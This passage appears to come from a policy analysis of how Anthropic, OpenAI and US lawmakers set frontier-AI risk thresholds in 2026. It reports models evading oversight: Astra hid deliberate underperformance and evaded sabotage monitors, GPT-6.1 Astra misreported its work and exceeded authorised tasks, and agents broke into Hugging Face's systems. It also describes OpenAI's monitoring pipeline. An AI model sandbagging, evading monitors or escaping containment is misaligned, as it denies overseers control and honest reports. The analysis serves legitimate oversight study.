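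Acting on a forecast also makes sense for this danger, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, staff have already done the research behind it. But outsiders can't test the forecast, because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and its forecasts were among the evidence it removed from METR's report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, so the company may have acted late.

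The determination did not oblige Anthropic to stop. It brought into play a list of safety work the company plans to do at this level, including:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- complete logs of critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and tendencies;
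- internal attempts to get round its safeguards that work better than its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws.

Some of this work had begun long before. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a goal on the last item on 6 October, nearly three months early, with an automated system that it compared with its bug bounties for biological weapons safeguards.

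The policy's firmer duties depend on whether Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must get an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers such a model, and it says Mythos 5.2 isn't one. The duty to delay can apply earlier, when such a model is imminent, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That would be hard to show while OpenAI reports strong progress towards its own automated AI researcher. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

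### The 14-day waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Every version of the company's policy has allowed this. But pausing releases doesn't by itself slow the company's internal research, which is the concern behind the AI research threshold.

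The announcement came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also set out principles for legislation, including evaluators placed inside companies and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but the one Anthropic adopted in November lasts 14 days.

A waiting period is useful if somebody can examine a model and act on the results before it ends. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, and METR needed 11 weeks for its study of the speed-up. Staff could repeat important tests and look for obvious problems in 14 days, but outside reviewers probably couldn't finish a thorough review. A 60-day wait would give reviewers their usual 30 days and leave the company another month to respond. The length matters less if the company can start the waiting period before the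 model is final, or if bad results don't extend it.

A longer wait would put Anthropic at a much greater disadvantage. It finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so a 90-day wait for one could last until the next was ready. In February, Anthropic justified separating its own plans from its recommendations to the industry by arguing that a company that waited alone might fall behind. The 14-day wait may be the longest it was willing to accept unless its competitors waited too.

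## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI still promises not to release a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic dropped the same promise in February 2026. OpenAI published the first version of the framework in December 2023 and the second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in April 2025.

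Version 2 of the framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing kind of severe harm significantly more likely and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat and also needs safeguards during development.

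The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Version 2 no longer covers persuasion, which OpenAI argued did not meet its criteria for severe harm. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the change in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* the day after Version 2 was published. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive".

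The EU code nevertheless requires signatories to address harmful manipulation. OpenAI covers it in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 for legal compliance in California and the EU. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The published document is only a summary of what OpenAI gives the AI Office, so the full version may go further.

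### Who evaluates, recommends and decides

Staff run automated tests on any model with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model needs safeguards, they also write a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

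Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a closer study, for example by outside experts. It then recommends release, further tests of the safeguards, or stronger protection.

OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The leadership also appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair, usually for a year at a time, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. But releases don't need the board's approval, so directors who disagree have to step in.

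The Safety Advisory Group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to adopt them. The same person can therefore decide both where a threshold is set and whether a model has reached it. At Anthropic, the board has to approve changes to the policy.

The framework leaves a lot to the judgement of the people who apply it. They decide whether a model has reached a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including test scores. OpenAI arranges outside testing if it thinks a model warrants it and a suitable tester is available. Most importantly, OpenAI never says how small a risk must be before safeguards have "sufficiently" minimised it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the suggested safeguards against misuse sensible but thought it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

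### The cyber thresholds phrase by phrase

A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The two ways the framework gives are automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets and automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities.

A model also counts as Critical if it has either of two abilities. The first is to find and write working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Given suitable tools, the model must be able to do this at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for a complete attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

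OpenAI does not define most of these terms in the framework. The table suggests evidence that could settle each one.

| Phrase | What is unclear | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "existing bottlenecks" (High) | Whether faster work by human attackers counts | The number of attacks a team of fixed size completes with and without the model |
| "end-to-end" (High and Critical) | Whether a person may choose the target or fix a failed step | Logs of every human action during a test attack |
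| "reasonably hardened" (High) | How good the defences must be | Results on test networks built to a published security standard, with staff defending them |
| "operationally relevant" (High) | Whether minor flaws count | A comparison with flaws that criminals have actually exploited |
| "all severity levels" (Critical) | Whether one exploit at each level is enough | Independent severity ratings for every flaw the model finds |
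| "many" (Critical) | How many systems, and of how many kinds | The success rate on a varied sample, with the pass mark fixed in advance |
| "critical systems" (Critical) | Whether a web browser counts, or only something like a power grid's controls | A list of eligible systems |
| "without human intervention" (Critical) | Whether experts may set up the tools or restart a failed attempt | Logs, plus repeat runs with no expert present |
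| "novel strategies" (Critical) | Whether a new combination of old methods counts | Blind comparison with records of past attacks by outside experts |

Tests alone can't determine what counts as "many" or "reasonably hardened". If a model breaks into four of ten systems, somebody still has to decide whether four is many. OpenAI could decide this before testing, for example by requiring working exploits in seven of ten listed systems within a week. A fixed list would become outdated, and models might learn the answers in training, but OpenAI could keep the list secret and publish the threshold.

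Stein-Perlman also objected that the word "automating" in the High threshold could exclude a model that made human hackers far more effective, which might happen long before a model automated their work. The EU code's chairs ran into the same problem with "completely automate" in their third draft. He thought the Critical threshold sounded "extremely high".

The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same wording for its second and third cyber tiers and adds examples, such as "long-running stealthy" campaigns. The examples make the tiers easier to picture but introduce more words that need interpretation.

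OpenAI was more precise about self-improvement. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold in this category is to produce a generational improvement, like the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Anthropic's threshold requires a doubling of the pace of progress, but the two companies use different baselines, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

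### How OpenAI classified Astra

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out the unreleased model Astra being Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.

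In May, OpenAI wrote that it sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that the model had done so. This is a sensible way to handle vague wording, because the company can add protection before its experts agree on what a word like "many" means.

OpenAI made the designation on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and published four main pieces of evidence:

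- Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the material in training.
- Staff therefore built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, that had become public between June and August. Astra succeeded much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and along the way it found and used two unknown flaws.
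- In an assessment led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer when the browser opened a web page.
- It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them. The evidence for "many" is weaker, because the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. The evidence for "without human intervention" is incomplete, because OpenAI didn't say how much the experts helped. OpenAI used a looser phrase in its summary of the threshold, "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI may have had further evidence that it didn't publish. If not, it read the threshold cautiously. That is the better way to err, but the next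 model's assessors could read the same words more strictly.

The appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes safeguards only for High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

OpenAI did not publish an update before the designation. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, mainly in response to a security incident in July, and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Whether this satisfied the halt clause depends on whether the requirements in its August and September posts count as a specified standard. The posts describe what the safeguards must achieve but not how reliably they must do so, so an outsider can't establish whether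 Astra met the standard.

### The safeguards and the release

OpenAI required protection against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. To guard against misuse, it trained the model to refuse forbidden requests, added automated filters and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and account limits have to stop the requests Astra doesn't refuse, about one in 12.

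To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting shortcut through the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this works inside the company. Detectors check every step and pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

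Astra's release depended partly on monitoring, but the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to hide deliberate underperformance, it escaped detection, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that it saw this mostly when it had told the model to evade detection.

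OpenAI released the model broadly on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. The ordinary version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers received the full cyber abilities first, and Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defenders, was to follow. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API ends. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

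OpenAI can therefore still release a model designated Critical to the public. The designation affects which abilities the public can use and how closely OpenAI monitors the model's use, and OpenAI's leadership decides when these measures are sufficient.

### If a competitor is less careful

OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

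Suppose a competitor releases a model that writes exploits for anyone who asks. Criminals can use that model, so OpenAI's strict refusals prevent few attacks but still obstruct defenders who need help quickly. Relaxing some refusals could then do more good than harm. Announcing the change publicly also gives critics a chance to object.

The weakness is that OpenAI's safeguards would then depend on the least careful developer. If that developer stops 20 per cent of harmful requests, OpenAI could stop 30 per cent and still meet the condition that its protection be stronger. Two companies with the same clause could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other, but every careful company could lower its safeguards to just above the worst developer's. A second poorly protected model may also add more risk than it seems to, because attackers who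 fail with one can try the other.

OpenAI would judge for itself whether the extra risk was meaningful. It might also struggle to confirm what a competitor's safeguards do, since companies keep the details secret. If it interprets "rigorously" strictly, it will seldom be able to use the clause.

In ordinary decisions, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. That part of the framework doesn't require a public announcement, so OpenAI could reach a similar result less visibly. OpenAI did not rely on the clause for Astra, whose safeguards it judged sufficient.

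The clause is still narrower than Anthropic's new policy, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards when nobody knows what competitors are doing, while Anthropic doesn't have to delay in that situation.

### The rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and the early results for Astra prompted the announcement. Version 2 concentrates on what happens when OpenAI deploys a model, and covers earlier stages mainly when the company forecasts a severe risk. OpenAI's forecast was wrong before the July incident. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules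 after the Hugging Face breach*).

At the same time, the Financial Times and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of who was doing the evaluations. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The newspaper did not withdraw its report (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In both accounts, separate leaders now handle subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

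Whether somebody looks at the dangers together matters more than what the team is called. The December 2023 version made the Preparedness team responsible for the technical work, maintaining the framework and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. Some risks cross subject areas, and Version 2 warns that a model with strong cyber skills that can also act alone for long periods might get around the safeguards against every other danger. A single head of safety could connect the separate findings, given enough time and staff.

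On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A safety case, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI called a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because models are harder to predict than reactors.

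The guidelines would change the decision chain considerably. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes the new process. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the case for a training run and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. The board's safety committee can read the documents.

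Under version 2, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group can't stop anything. Giving each reviewer a veto would protect against one overconfident executive, though they all work for a company that needs new models. Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the plan might not be enough but would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

That day OpenAI also confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went beyond the tasks users had authorised. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

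Version 2 has no published threshold for honesty or for staying within a task. It lists good behaviour only as one of several possible arguments that a powerful model is safe. OpenAI therefore released the model that had crossed its highest cyber threshold and withheld the next one for failing a standard whose level it hasn't published. Both decisions may have been right, since a powerful model that respects limits can be safer than one that ignores them, but nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted them from the framework.

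OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by the start of December 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that in October it updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it has also proposed thresholds for the whole industry.

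OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the fullest recent account of its practice. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Frontier training takes place without live internet access. OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas version 2 of the framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope. The post may be loosely worded, but until a new framework appears, staff and outsiders have no statement of which description of the group's role applies.

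## The harm threshold in US state laws and federal bills

California law sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. This is much lower than the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework. Legislators set California's threshold in 2025 to tell companies which risks they must assess and report. A year later, Anthropic put it into a draft federal bill as a condition for stopping a model.

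### SB 1047 and its $500 million

State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. An early version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, concerned models with a "hazardous capability", the ability to enable certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without them. One was a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused "mass casualties", with no number specified. The others were at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. Later versions called these "critical harms" and kept the $500 million threshold.

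The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It prohibited the release of any such model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required developers to undergo outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. A first offence could cost a developer up to 10 per cent of what it had spent on computing power to train the model.

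Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the coverage rules but did not mention the $500 million harm threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones, and that the bill imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, and appointed a working group to provide one.

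### SB 53 and the number 50

Academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group, which reported in June 2025. They advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger that models add to what older technologies such as search engines already make possible. They also warned against relying on a single measure to decide what a law covers, and wanted the state to be able to change the measures as well as the threshold numbers.

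Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dropped the ban on dangerous releases and focused on disclosure. In July 2025, it defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). By September, the casualty threshold had fallen to 50 people. The committee's second analysis lists more than a dozen changes that narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, but the lower threshold broadened it and may have been a concession to supporters. To explain the definition, the committee cites the working group's advice on marginal risk, which can justify the choice of dangers but not the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

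The drafters also narrowed which harms count toward the threshold. In July the harm could arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but in September only from a single incident. Suppose a model breaks into 150 banks on its own and steals $10 million from each. The thefts total $1.5 billion and would probably have counted as one scheme under the July text. Under the September text, the developer could argue that they were 150 separate incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold. The drafters also excluded losses in the value of shares, so a cyberattack that costs $200 million to repair and cuts the victim's market value by $3 billion would still fall well below the threshold.

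The harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk. It prescribes no such thresholds itself. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the US advocacy group ARI, objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

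Developers must also report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Some of these incidents fall far below the catastrophe threshold. For example, a developer must file a report if it loses control of a model and one person is injured as a result.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, while SB 53 was still under negotiation. The bill set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, and like SB 1047 it prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that the bill was stricter about causation, counting harm from a person's misuse of a model only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer had done.

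Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. They lowered the harm threshold from 100 people to 50 and removed the ban on releases. They also defined a large developer by annual revenue of $500 million instead of $100 million spent on training compute. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

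Hochul said the changes were meant to give the leading technology states a common standard. That is a good reason for New York to use California's number, since a company can then prepare one assessment for both states. But it means that New York's threshold of 50 has no more analysis behind it than California's.

### Which companies are covered

Two other numbers in SB 53 determine who has to comply. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

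Legislators did give reasons for the coverage thresholds. In a statement in a California Legislature analysis, Wiener defended the compute threshold by saying that companies above it spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training and can afford to comply. The Assembly committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July 2025 to avoid overburdening smaller startups, then raised it to $500 million in September to meet objections. The thresholds therefore mainly reflect which companies can afford to comply, since compute is only loosely related to danger and revenue is almost unrelated to it.

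The table shows what would happen if California replaced each number with one from another text or an earlier draft.

| Number in SB 53 | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people | More than 100 (SB 53 in July 2025) | A chemical attack that seriously injures 70 people would no longer count, unless it also caused more than $1 billion of damage |
| More than $1 billion | At least $500 million (SB 1047) | An autonomous cyberattack that costs $700 million would count |
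| 10^26 operations | 10^25 (EU AI Act) | A company whose largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about new models |
| $500 million in revenue | $100 million (SB 53 in July 2025) | A frontier developer that earns $200 million would also have to publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments |

The first two changes would add or remove kinds of harm for companies already covered, while the last two would only add companies. A company's duties depend on both its revenue and the computation used for its models. A company with $50 billion in revenue and no model above 10^26 operations has no duties under the law. A laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and has a model well above the threshold, but has nothing to sell, has only the lighter duties.

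Anthropic addressed the second case in a federal policy framework published in June 2026. The framework would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* puts the framework's compute threshold at 10^25, a tenth of California's.

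From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine who the law covers. These recommendations do not cover the definition of a catastrophe, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same unless the legislature changes them.

### The AEGIS draft

Anthropic's draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, is dated 29 September 2026, exactly a year after Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic shared it with a few congressional offices, and Politico covered it on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework (The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*).

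Much of the draft resembles SB 53, with safety frameworks, reports on new models, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. The main addition is a procedure for suspending a model, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today describe:

1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department regularly assess each developer and its models. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
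2. An evaluator that finds an "imminent enumerated risk" must tell the department within 72 hours. The risk must be of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion of damage, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
3. If the department agrees, it can ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
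4. The judge decides. The order can cover use inside the company as well as public release.

No other federal department or officer could suspend a model. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

### From reporting duty to court order

In SB 53, the formula determines which scenarios a company should consider, and the risk only has to be "foreseeable and material". A high threshold does limited harm, because mostly the same precautions apply to an attack that would kill 60 people as to one that would kill 30. If the company assesses a risk that turns out to be small, it wastes some staff time.

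Under the AEGIS draft, government lawyers must prove to a judge that the risk meets the formula and that the harm is imminent before the court can act. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives a terrorist group a 2 per cent chance of releasing a pathogen within a year, and that the release would kill 10,000 people. The expected loss is 200 lives. A developer should treat this as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but a judge could reasonably decide that a 2 per cent chance within a year doesn't make the harm imminent. If a model were instead about to cause $600 million of damage to a payment network, the harm would be imminent, but the court still couldn't act because the damage would be too small.

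The number also matters more because an unnecessary suspension could lose a company a large part of its revenue and its customers' trust, while an unnecessary report would do little harm. This difference justifies a higher standard of proof for a suspension than for a reporting duty. It doesn't show whether 50 deaths is the right point at which a court may act, and the California legislators who chose that number weren't trying to answer that question.

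### Calvin's criticism and Cimino's reply

Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Calvin wrote that the draft bill would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than they are under existing law. He objected most to the combination of two provisions.

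The first, as Calvin reads the draft, would stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model to protect their citizens from imminent catastrophe. The second would make the remaining federal power hard to use. The agency would have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent and show in detail why no alternative would prevent it, and the court would give the agency's judgement no special weight. The court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, but the draft lists no considerations in favour of suspension.

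Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the threshold came "directly from existing standards in California law" and would not free companies from liability, but he accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". He argued that the power to suspend a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, though the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Anthropic also planned to revise the section on state laws to make clear that states would keep an important role, for example in standards for evaluators.

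Cimino was right about where the number came from, but that doesn't answer Calvin, because in California the number doesn't limit anyone's power to stop a model. Cimino's comparison with occupational safety also weakens the case for the draft. US law lets the Labor Department ask a court to shut down a dangerous workplace in an emergency, even if only one worker's life is at risk. If 50 workers had to be at risk, inspectors could hardly ever use this power.

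The best argument for a strict test is that a president could use the power against a company he disliked. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and thought this fear might explain its weak emergency powers. Anthropic has some reason for the fear. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that in June 2026 US export controls forced the company to suspend access to two models for almost three weeks. Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls, but that seems to conflict with a clause that bars every other department from suspending a model. A later version would have to settle whether the clause or export controls prevail.

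Congress could also prevent abuse without a strict test. It could let the department suspend a model for a few days on weaker evidence, then require a judge to confirm or cancel the order at the end. A company would lose some revenue if the department was wrong, but that loss is small compared with the catastrophes the bill describes. Mowshowitz wanted something similar, with the suspension first and the argument afterwards.

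Mowshowitz also pointed to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which he thought any reasonable person would want reported although it came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion. He overstated when he wrote that such an incident "would not trigger anything", because the AEGIS draft requires a report when a model breaks out of containment and gains access to outside systems. But the draft would not have allowed a court to intervene unless somebody could show that a far worse incident was about to follow.

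Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, objected that the draft was weaker than Anthropic's own framework and, in places, weaker than the state laws it would replace. The framework said in June that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime was at least as strong as the framework's best measures.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival in the House is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, helped write it. It began as part of a 269-page discussion draft that they published in June 2026. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that draft also covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and lawyers at DLA Piper thought it drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft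 into 11 bills so that each could go to a single House committee.

The FRONTIER Act would require companies to show "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", in the words of Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI. Private verification organisations would need a licence from the government, which could revoke it if their work proved unreliable. The AEGIS draft would only require evaluators to register. Bullock considers licensing essential because unlicensed evaluators would compete for developers' business by being cheap and undemanding.

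Bullock also judged the FRONTIER Act much stronger on emergency shutdowns and on rulemaking, which would let officials add detailed requirements later. But Fathom, which supports the bill, asked Congress to give the government more ways to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The House bill may therefore have some of the same difficulty with imminence.

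Trahan's office told Broadband Breakfast that the federal rules would override frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still waiting in the Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, according to the same report. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

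### The Senate draft

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would impose a duty of care, requiring AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test the models, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Reuters, which reported on the talks, could not establish what would count as reasonable.

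The senators were also considering letting the government block unsafe models, which companies could then challenge in court (CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). This would reverse the order in the AEGIS draft. A company would have to go to court to unblock its model, whereas under Anthropic's procedure the government has to go to court to block it. If a hearing takes three weeks, a dangerous model could stay in use during that time under Anthropic's procedure but be out of use under the Senate proposal. Like the two other texts, the Senate proposal would block some state laws.

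*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. On 14 September they were still negotiating, and President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI. In November, Baker Botts still described the AEGIS text as an early private draft and one of several competing proposals in Congress.

### Amodei's five principles

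On 30 November, two months after the date on the AEGIS draft, Anthropic's chief executive proposed something considerably stronger. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
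- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

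The second and fifth principles would move the decision away from the harm formula. A regulator would have to prove only that a model had passed a stated level of ability without adequate protection, not that 50 people were about to die. Testers can investigate this before release. Amodei suggested no values for the levels and would leave them to a qualified agency, such as CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

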